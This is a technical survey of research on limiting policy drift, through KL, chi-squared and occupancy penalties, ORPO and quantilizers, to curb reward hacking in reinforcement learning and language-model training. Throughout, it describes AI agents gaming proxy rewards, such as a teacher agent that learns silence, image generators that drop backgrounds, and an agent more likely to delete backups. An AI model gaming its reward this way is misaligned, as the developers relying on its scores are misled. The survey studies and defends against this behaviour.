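Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small errors in actions can have large consequences for robots that learn by imitation. In their setting, the environment is damped both on its own and under the expert's control. They construct tasks in which an imitator can closely match the expert in the states the expert visits but still go badly wrong when it acts for itself. For smooth policies with no randomness, or with the same randomness in every state, the error grows at least in proportion to $1.05^H$ over $H$ steps, until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130.

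The imitator fails because it can't tell from demonstrations alone which of two possible environments it is in, and a policy that is stable in one amplifies errors in the other. In simulations, policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better. If the environment itself is unstable, a proof shows that no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth in errors.

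A limit on the probability of acting differently is much stronger. If the new policy departs from the base policy's action with probability at most 0.0001 per step, the chance that it departs at all in 100 steps is at most 1%, even in an unstable environment. But this limit is hard to meet when actions are continuous. If one policy always steers at 5 degrees and another always steers at 5.001 degrees, the total variation distance between them is 1, the largest possible value.

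### Slightly less insulin

Small changes in action probabilities can also add up. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulation where an agent reads the glucose level of a patient with type 1 diabetes and chooses the insulin dose. The true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, but the proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin. The base policy imitates a conventional controller that the simulator's designers tuned.

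In their example, a policy trained on the proxy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy. Its action probabilities in a given state are close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose level is typically far outside the healthy range.

For example, suppose a pump gives a dose every five minutes, and each dose is drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0.1 units and a standard deviation of 0.03. A new policy lowers the average to 0.094. The KL divergence between the policies is only 0.02 nats per dose, and it would be hard to tell from one dose which policy produced it. Over the 288 doses in a day, the random variation largely cancels, so the total typically varies by about 0.5 units. But the reductions add up, and the patient gets 1.7 units less on average.

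### A definition of reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues had to define reward hacking before they could say when a limit prevents it. Defining it as any case where optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward is too broad, because that includes absurd proxies such as the negative of the true reward. Only the true reward, up to a change of scale, met an earlier definition of an unhackable proxy.

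Under their own definition, a reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Average speed qualifies as a proxy for traffic flow, because the definition allows a proxy to be arbitrarily wrong about situations the base policy never produces. Learned rewards can also qualify. If a reward model's average squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the model's correlation with the true reward is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

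Under this definition, a policy that improves only slightly on the base policy also isn't hacking, even if it could have improved far more. This standard is easy to meet when the base policy is poor.

### What an occupancy limit guarantees

The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues concerns the occupancy measure $\mu$, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time:

$$G\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}\Big).$$

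- $G$ is the new policy's gain in average true reward over the base policy. The unit is the standard deviation of the true reward across the base policy's states and actions.
- $\tilde G$ is the gain in proxy reward, measured in the same way.
- $1-r^2$ is the share of the proxy's variance that a straight-line relationship with the true reward leaves unexplained.
- $\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures.

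The new policy must never do anything that the base policy never does, since the chi-squared divergence would then be infinite.

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an error. Optimization may raise the proxy by increasing visits to states where the error is large. But the average of any quantity can change by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. For the error, this limit is the square-root term in the formula. Any proxy gain beyond this limit must come from the true reward, and dividing that excess by $r$ converts it into units of true reward.

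Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.25. The square root is $0.8\times 0.5=0.4$. A proxy gain of 0.45 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.08, while a proxy gain of 0.3 guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.17.

The largest possible proxy gain at this divergence is 0.5, and a policy must achieve at least 80% of it before the theorem guarantees any improvement. This threshold rises to 95% with a correlation of 0.3 and falls to 44% with a correlation of 0.9. Policies that gain a lot of proxy reward for little drift are therefore more likely to qualify for the guarantee.

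The base policy has no gain and no drift, so the right-hand side is zero for it. Whichever policy makes the right-hand side largest therefore earns at least as much true reward as the base policy. This gives the objective

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})},\qquad \lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the average proxy reward and $\tilde\sigma$ is its standard deviation under the base policy.

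Maximizing the right-hand side prevents reward hacking, but it may also prevent improvement over the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation below 1, there is an environment where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards but the right-hand side never rises above zero.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation and derive a tighter bound:

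$$G\ \ge\ r\,\tilde G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})-\tilde G^2}.$$

In the example, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.08 to 0.10, and the largest possible loss shrinks from 0.17 to 0.14. But both bounds cross zero at the same proxy gain, 0.4, so the tighter bound guarantees an improvement only in cases where the looser one already did.

### Why action limits can't give this guarantee

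Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give such a guarantee. The result covers every penalty that grows with an f-divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the steps of a run. For any such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy has a better penalized score than the base policy but a lower true reward.

The proof uses a good state and a bad state, and the agent can never leave the bad one. The proxy rates the bad state above the good one, but it is right in two other states, which keeps the overall correlation positive. With a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy has a 1% chance of leaving the good state at each step, and the new policy has a 2% chance.

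| Discount factor | Chance of leaving per step | Action KL in the good state | Share of time in the bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% → 2% | 0.0039 nats | 50% → 67% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.00039 nats | 50% → 67% |

The last column covers only time in the good and bad states. As the discount factor approaches 1, the agent acts over a longer period and the divergence between the actions shrinks towards zero, but the harm stays the same. For any penalty strength, there is an environment that runs long enough to make the penalty negligible. The chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures doesn't shrink, and is about 0.11 in both rows.

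### What a limit on the total would do

This result may seem to contradict the chain rule for KL, by which the action divergences in a run add up to the divergence between whole courses of events. Occupancy can't drift further than that sum allows. To see this, imagine stopping each run at random, with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. The distribution of the last state and action is then exactly the occupancy measure, so the chain rule and the data-processing inequality give

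$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The penalty in the proof uses the average per step, which is this total multiplied by $1-\gamma$. If the agent starts in the good state, the total is about 0.13 nats with a discount factor of either 0.99 or 0.999, but the average is about 0.0013 nats with 0.99 and 0.00013 with 0.999.

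A strict enough limit on the total KL divergence protects the outcome, but developers must tighten the limit per step as runs get longer. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality shows that a total of 0.02 nats keeps its average from falling by more than 0.1. This bound can't show that the true reward has improved, and a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee the small chi-squared divergence that the main theorem needs.

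A limit on the total can also be needlessly strict. The insulin pump's 0.02 nats per dose add up to 5.8 nats a day. Limiting the daily total to 0.02 nats would allow the average dose to change by only about 0.35%, which leaves little room for better treatment. The limit also penalizes changes that hardly matter. If the pump alternated between giving 0.03 units more and 0.03 units less than usual, the total would be 144 nats a day, but the patient would still get the usual amount of insulin over every ten minutes.

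### How ORPO limits occupancy

The second network that Laidlaw and colleagues use to estimate occupancy divergence is part of an algorithm called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy the same number of times.
2. Train the second network, called the discriminator, to tell which policy produced each state and action. When fully trained, its output $d(s,a)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures.
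3. Average $e^{d}-1$ over the current policy's data to estimate the chi-squared divergence.
4. Subtract $\lambda\,(e^{d}-1)$, divided by the square root of that estimate, from the proxy reward for each state and action.
5. Update the policy with PPO on these adjusted rewards, and repeat.

If the new policy reaches a state as often as the base policy does, an action in that state keeps its original reward. If the new policy reaches the state ten times as often, the action's reward falls by $9\lambda$ divided by that square root.

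Estimation weakens the guarantee. The exponential can become so large that training breaks down, so the adjustment to each reward is capped. The cap applies where the new policy goes to places the base policy rarely visits, which is where the theory requires the largest penalties. But making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results very little.

Liu and colleagues found that ORPO policies still visited some states and actions that the base policy never reached. They attribute this to too few discriminator updates in each round, and training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits. They detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose environments, but caution that the discriminator may have missed rare events. In their analysis, one part of the estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that part takes 16 times as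 many samples.

### Results in four environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the limits in the glucose and traffic simulators and two other environments. In one, an agent sets lockdown rules during a simulated pandemic, and the proxy leaves out the political damage. In the other, a robot waters tomatoes in a small grid, and standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, at each method's best penalty strength.

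| Limit | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no limit | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 6.24 |
| State-only occupancy chi-squared | −54.7 | −2.18 | −10.68 | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy chi-squared | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 |
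| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

In the glucose simulator, action limits prevented the disaster but brought no improvement. The action KL penalty didn't beat the base policy at any of 14 strengths. The state-action occupancy limit achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. It also did best in traffic, but the action limits did almost as well there.

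The choice of outcome variable matters too. Limiting states alone barely improved on the base policy in traffic and did much worse than limiting actions, but in the pandemic it did better than any other chi-squared limit. The theorem covers state-only limits if the rewards depend only on the state. Liu and colleagues list acceleration in both traffic rewards. Acceleration depends on how a car drives from moment to moment, so a record of states alone may leave out part of what determines the reward. This may explain the poor traffic result, although nobody has tested it.

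These results also depend on the penalty strength. Liu and colleagues point out that the original ORPO experiments chose it using the true reward, which developers don't have in practice. In traffic, the choice was critical. With the state-action chi-squared penalty at 0.00004, the median was −1,150. At 0.00002 it was −1,350, but results varied so widely between runs that at least one must have gone badly wrong. At 0.00001 it was about −54,000, nearly as bad as having no limit.

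The theory offers $\tilde\sigma$ as a cautious choice of penalty strength. Developers can measure it without the true reward, and the penalty never needs to be stronger because $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is at most 1. At that strength, the state-action limit did better than the base policy in traffic (−1,850) and on the tomatoes (7.99), and roughly matched it in the pandemic (−12.20). But in the glucose simulator the median was −113,300, much worse than the base policy's −72,600. The theorem rules out such a result when the optimization and the divergence are exact, so the failure probably comes from errors in training or estimation.

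Liu and colleagues instead train the policy against the worst true reward that the assumed correlation allows. Their policies did better than ORPO's under these worst-case rewards and were competitive on the actual true reward. The method still needs a value for the correlation. They tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

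### Chatbots and agents with tools

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, limits on actions and limits on occupancy are equivalent. The prompt is the state, the whole reply is the action, and the run ends after the reply. The model does not influence which prompts arrive, so its occupancy measure can change only if its replies change. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in this setting, any f-divergence between two models' occupancy measures equals the same divergence between their reply distributions, averaged over prompts.

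A similar result holds for KL if each token counts as a separate action. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the state contains all the earlier actions, and the occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of the per-token KLs.

When a model uses tools or talks to people over several turns, the results depend on other programs and people, and many different sequences of commands can lead to the same state. Two agents may write quite different code and leave identical files. A KL limit on the text then penalizes a difference that doesn't affect the files.

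A small change in the text can also have a large effect. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands in a task, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of permanently deleting an important folder. If training raises this chance to one in 1,000, the KL is only 0.0014 nats per command. But the chance of losing the folder during the task rises from 2% to 18%, and the average share of the task spent without it rises from 1% to 9%. A limit on occupancy would capture this change if the recorded state included the folder. Choosing what to record is also difficult when penalizing an agent's side effects.

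### When no penalty strength works

Even an exact occupancy penalty may be unable to separate hacking from real improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four small grid environments. In one of them, a robot should collect diamonds and avoid rocks, but a switch makes rocks appear more valuable than diamonds. They trained three policies for each environment:

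- a safe policy, trained where the hack was impossible, which served as the base policy;
- a hacking policy, trained on the faulty reward;
- an ideal policy, trained on the true reward.

They estimated each policy's faulty reward and occupancy measure from 1,000 runs. They then scored each policy by its faulty reward minus $\lambda$ times its divergence from the safe policy, and checked whether any positive $\lambda$ would give the ideal policy the highest score of the three.

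The ideal policy can score highest only if it gains more proxy reward per unit of drift than the hacking policy does. Suppose the ideal policy gains 10 points over the safe one with a drift of 2, and the hacking policy gains 30 with a drift of 4. The ideal policy beats the safe one only if $\lambda$ is below 5 and beats the hacking one only if $\lambda$ is above 10, so no value of $\lambda$ makes it the best of the three. If the hack required a drift of 8, any $\lambda$ between 3.3 and 5 would.

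The table shows the share of ten training runs in which a suitable $\lambda$ existed. The researchers made the policies random in two ways. The "graded" policies choose better-rated actions more often, and the "mostly best" policies usually take the best-rated action but act at random 5% of the time.

| Policies | Divergence | Moving a box | Absent supervisor | Tomatoes | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
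| Graded | Square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Graded | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly best | Square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly best | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable penalty existed in only 42 of the 160 cases, and never for rocks and diamonds. Even where one existed, a developer would have to find it without knowing the true reward, and the same value might not work in the next run.

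The test compares three fixed policies, though, while ORPO can learn one in between. Such a policy might improve on the safe one without hacking, and the theorem guarantees only that the true reward won't fall. The test therefore shows that the penalty often can't select the best policy, but it leaves open whether the penalty can prevent hacking.

The base policy may also explain part of the failure. Laidlaw and colleagues got good results in a tomato environment with a base policy trained on the true reward, which they then made act at random 10% of the time. That policy already did most of the right things, so small changes were enough to improve it. The safe policy of Opryshko and colleagues had learned in a different version of the environment, and the ideal policy may have been much further from it.

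Their alternative doesn't limit drift. Before learning from a surprising new experience, the agent predicts how it would behave with and without that lesson. It discards the experience if its current reward estimate is lower for the behaviour with the lesson. This performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all four grids and three simulated robot tasks. The method needs initial data without any hacking, and training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks. On the tomato task, it worked only when the researchers also gave the agent a model of the environment that the false appearance of watered tomatoes couldn't affect.

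## When does a limit on outputs fail too?

The usual output limit for a language model is a KL penalty for drifting from the base model. It constrains the model's behaviour far more directly than a limit on weights does, but it can still fail, and the formula for its optimum shows where.

### What a KL penalty promises

As before, training maximizes the average proxy reward $r$ minus $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, where $\lambda$ is the price of drift from the base model $Q$ (many papers write $\beta$). To see why the optimum has the form given earlier, write it as

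$$P^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,Q(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda},\qquad Z=\sum_x Q(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(x)=\lambda\ln\frac{P^*(x)}{Q(x)}+\lambda\ln Z$. Putting this in place of $r$ turns the objective into

$$\lambda\ln Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|P^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $P$, and the KL divergence is zero if $P=P^*$ and positive otherwise. So $P^*$ is the optimum.

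*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as an update of beliefs, in which the base model is the prior and $e^{r(x)/\lambda}$ is the evidence from the reward. Without the penalty, the optimum would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward were perfect. The penalty preserves variety but almost always lowers the average reward.

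Under this formula, an output that the base model never produces stays impossible, and outputs with equal rewards keep their relative odds. The optimum's proxy reward minus its drift penalty must also be at least the base model's proxy reward, since the base model has no drift. The optimum's drift in nats is therefore at most its gain in proxy reward divided by $\lambda$.

The penalty does not depend on the true reward. *GARDO* (2025) points out that if two pictures are equally likely under the base model, which one becomes more common depends only on the proxy. Suppose the proxy wrongly scores the worse picture one point higher. With a penalty weight of $\lambda=0.5$, the worse picture becomes $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as likely as the better one. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks this factor, but the worse picture remains more likely. *GARDO* proposes a selective, adaptive penalty, since the proxy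 does no harm when it ranks two pictures correctly.

### How common can a rare output become?

Suppose the base model produces some harmful kind of output once in a million times. The cheapest way to raise an event's probability from $b$ to $p$ is to scale up every output in the event by one factor and scale down all the others by another. By the data-processing inequality, no other change costs less. The divergences then depend only on $b$ and $p$:

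$$\mathrm{KL}=p\ln\frac{p}{b}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-b},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{(p-b)^2}{b(1-b)}.$$

Setting each divergence to 1 and solving for $p$ gives the highest probability the event can reach. The last column instead gives the highest probability when no output may become more than 10 times as likely as before.

| Base probability | KL of 1 nat | Chi-squared of 1 | Ratio of at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
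| 1 in 100 | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 0.003% | 0.000001% |

A KL limit of one nat is modest for a whole answer, yet it allows a one-in-a-million output to appear in almost one answer in ten. The new probability is 95,000 times the old one, but KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 11.5. Making the output a thousand times rarer to begin with barely helps. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that as the log-ratio between the new and old probabilities grows, the KL penalty for an output rises linearly, while the chi-squared penalty rises exponentially.

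The three columns aren't equally strict in general. A ratio cap of 10 allows a KL of up to 2.3 nats and would let a 5% event rise to 50%, compared with 27% under the chi-squared limit. The ratio cap has an advantage only for rare events.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the two penalties on a chatbot, with a large reward model standing in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With each penalty at its best strength, the median score was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, which was 0.27. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

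### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent called a $q$-quantilizer around a ratio cap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as an alternative to agents that maximize a score. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible outputs by proxy reward, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities under the base policy. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth, so no output can become more than 10 times as likely as it was under the base policy.

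This caps the expected cost of everything the proxy leaves out. If $c(x)$ is a hidden cost that is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c].$$

A quantilizer's guarantee is useful if the base policy's average hidden cost is tolerable, even if nobody knows what that cost is. Suppose the base policy's plans have an average proxy score of 50 and an average hidden cost of 1. If the top tenth of plans averages a score of 80, a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees an average of at least $80-10=70$ after hidden costs. If the top hundredth averages 95, a 0.01-quantilizer guarantees only $95-100=-5$, because the average score rises by 15 while the largest possible average hidden cost rises by 90.

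*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization if hidden costs can be arbitrarily large and all one knows is their average under the base policy. Carey then shows that this result depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. If the proxy can underestimate a plan's value by any amount but overestimate it only by a limited amount, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base policy or maximizing the proxy. If errors in both directions are unlimited, only copying the base policy has any guarantee.

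Carey tested approximate quantilizers, which were networks trained on the best-scoring human demonstrations, in three simple games with faulty proxies. They beat agents trained to maximize the proxy in all three. In the hopping robot game, imitating the top 1% of demonstrations also did much better than imitating all of them. In the other two games it did somewhat worse, including in pinball, the only game where the theorem applied. Because the networks only approximated a quantilizer, this is weak evidence against the theorem's usefulness, but it shows that the guarantee is easy to lose in practice.

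MIRI notes that quantilization depends on the choice of base distribution and behaves poorly in repeated settings. If an agent quantilizes each of 10 actions separately with $q=0.1$, a particular sequence of actions can become $10^{10}$ times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but the agent then has to sample and rank them.

### When a few outputs score far too high

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a small KL divergence may not limit the proxy reward at all. This holds if the reward has a heavy tail under the base model, meaning that the probability of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

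For example, suppose the base model's score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for every $t$ above 1. An optimizer can leave nearly all outputs alone and occasionally produce one with an enormous score:

| How often | Score | Probability under the base model | Gain in average score | KL, nats | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Above 10 thousand | $10^{-12}$ | 150 | 0.22 | $10^{8}$ |
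| 0.01% | Above 1 million | $10^{-18}$ | 150 | 0.0031 | $10^{10}$ |
| 0.0001% | Above 100 million | $10^{-24}$ | 150 | 0.00004 | $10^{12}$ |

The average gain stays the same while the KL shrinks towards zero. Under an exponential tail, where a score exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, the same gain would require a KL of at least 145 nats. Replacing the hard limit with a penalty doesn't help, because with a heavy tail the sum $Z$ in the optimum is infinite for every $\lambda$, so no best $P$ exists.

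Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic because the true reward need not improve at all. But a model this close to the base model behaves almost exactly like it, so its average quality can't fall much if the true reward is bounded. The developer sees a huge improvement in the score with no matching improvement in quality, and the rare high-scoring outputs could be anything.

The proof would matter less if real reward models had light tails, and the ones that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly seem to. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence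 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find sequences with higher scores, but these results don't suggest that a small divergence can produce a large gain in reward.

A limit on outputs can fail even when the proxy's error is light-tailed, if that error depends on true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed and has no upper bound, then lowering $\lambda$ raises the true reward without limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice. For example, a proxy might score very good and very bad answers exactly right but make large errors, averaging zero, on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers that it overrates, and strong optimization selects those. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why, in other researchers' experiments,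 true quality eventually fell as models drifted from the base.

Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but it can also remove the distinction between bad outcomes and much worse ones. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed. Clipped rewards would penalize a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, change the distance instead. They use the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$:

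$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1, equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ at $\alpha=2$, and approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. The three limits in the rare-event table therefore belong to one family. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any $\alpha$ above 1, a fixed limit on this divergence bounds the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails.

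That class doesn't include the $1/t^3$ tail, but a chi-squared limit works there too. The average score can rise by at most 0.87 (its standard deviation) times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared limit of 1 therefore allows a gain of at most 0.87, while the strategies in the table need a divergence of 100 million or more.

The optimum changes as well. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring outputs, Zhang and colleagues show that the new probability of an output is proportional to

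$$Q(x)\,\max(0,\,r(x)-h)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where $h$ is a threshold that the limit determines. At $\alpha=2$, an output's weight grows in proportion to its score above the threshold, instead of exponentially. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and every output above the threshold gets the same weight, which is Taylor's quantilizer.

To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a proxy reward whose tails they had made heavy by raising scores to powers of up to 10. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Penalties using higher-order Rényi divergences gave a steadier relationship between the two. However, they used the same penalty coefficient for every order, and the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so some of the benefit may come from a stricter penalty.

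### When the base model only predicts a trusted person

So far we have assumed that the base model is trustworthy, but in practice it is usually a predictor trained on what people wrote or did. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to a good predictor of a trusted person doesn't guarantee staying close to the person.

Part of the problem is that KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted operator never deletes the backups, and a predictor of the operator gives deletion a probability of 0.1%. The predictor is excellent by the usual measure, since the KL from operator to predictor is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the predictor has a KL of zero from it. But the KL from agent to operator is infinite, because the agent sometimes deletes the backups, which the operator never does.

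A careful predictor can't avoid giving such actions some probability, particularly in situations it hasn't seen. Cohen and colleagues make this precise with an idealized predictor that considers every computer program that might describe the person and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person well, and pick a simple event that has never happened.
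2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then pursues the reward as effectively as it can.
3. The second program needs only some extra code, say $\Delta$ bits, to describe the event, the reward and a search for good plans. Its prior weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original.
4. Until the event happens, both programs predict the same things, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
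5. Once it happens, an agent can follow the second program for the rest of its life at a total KL of at most $\Delta\ln 2$ nats.

More training data helps only by raising the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extraordinarily slowly.

How worrying this is depends on $\Delta$. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, the agent could need up to 693 nats, far more than any sensible limit for one answer, but it would need them only once. An allowance of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 693 nats in about 700,000 tokens, so a long-running agent could accumulate enough if unused allowance carried over. The idealized predictor can't be computed, so the theorem shows a tendency that real models may share but doesn't prove that any of them do.

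Cohen and colleagues looked for this tendency in Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a student's replies sounded positive. The base model played the student and was also the reference for KL. An ordinary per-token penalty was hard to tune because it either stopped mattering once the agent found a rewarding strategy or was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the 256-token conversation.

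With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. Later silences used almost none of it, because the base model, given a silent conversation, predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same behavior with moderate success.

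With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something the base model does in only about one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that teachers in real conversations fall silent that often, so the agent's behavior probably differed more from people's than from that of the base model that imitates them. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and picked the base model's teacher over the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of cases and over the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%.

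Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower KL per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. An agent can therefore use its budget at the start to change its behaviour completely and still have a low average KL per token.

The experiment supports the claim that when a limit is measured against a predictor, continuing simple, unlikely behaviour incurs little penalty. It doesn't test whether the most rewarding strategies are generally simple, and the silent teacher was unhelpful but not dangerous.

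Limiting total variation instead of KL divergence would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed reward, even if the reference is the trusted person. The agent could put 1% of its probability on an action the person never takes, which any finite KL limit would forbid.

The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic predictor. It keeps a set of plausible descriptions of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability found in any of them. If three descriptions give an action probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, and give the only alternative 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the predictor uses 0.5 and 0.3. These add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is the probability that it asks for help.

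If the correct description is in the set, the pessimistic predictor never gives an action more probability than the person would, so any agent within a given KL of the predictor is within the same KL of the person. If even one plausible description rules out an action, that action becomes impossible.

Nobody yet knows how to build such a predictor at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several models trained separately might approximate the set, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible. The agent also needs people available to answer its questions, although an earlier proof shows that it asks less and less often.

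### Slower hacking in image models

A KL penalty can also work as intended and still only delay the problem. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained image generators with reinforcement learning. When the reward came from GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects, the generators soon produced the right objects with simplified or missing backgrounds. When the reward was based on human preferences, they kept producing the same few styles and colours.

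Liang and colleagues found that a KL penalty slowed the rise in reward. But at similar rewards, runs with and without the penalty produced pictures with similar faults. The researchers conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long the hacking takes.

Their comparison is visual, and they don't report how far each run had drifted, but the result fits the formula for the optimum. Under the penalty, the optimum is the closest distribution that achieves a given proxy reward. If leaving out the background is the closest way to achieve that reward, the optimum leaves it out. A strong enough penalty would keep the reward below the level where backgrounds disappear, but it would also prevent any real improvement beyond that level.

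Adding a second reward changed the pictures more. With a human-preference score alongside GenEval, the generators kept the requested objects and drew richer scenes. But adding rewards lowered the GenEval score. When Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on three rewards together, it scored 0.92, compared with 0.98 when GenEval was the only reward. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The faults still came back if training went on long enough, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early.

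### When the reference is flawed

A model that copies its reference perfectly has no drift and makes all the same mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, states that a KL limit keeps hacking rare only if both the KL and the reference's own rate of hacking are small. Under a limit of 0.1 nats, hacking can rise from one case in a million to about 1.2%. If the reference already hacks 5% of the time, the same limit allows about 17%, and even the tightest limit lets the rate stay at 5%.

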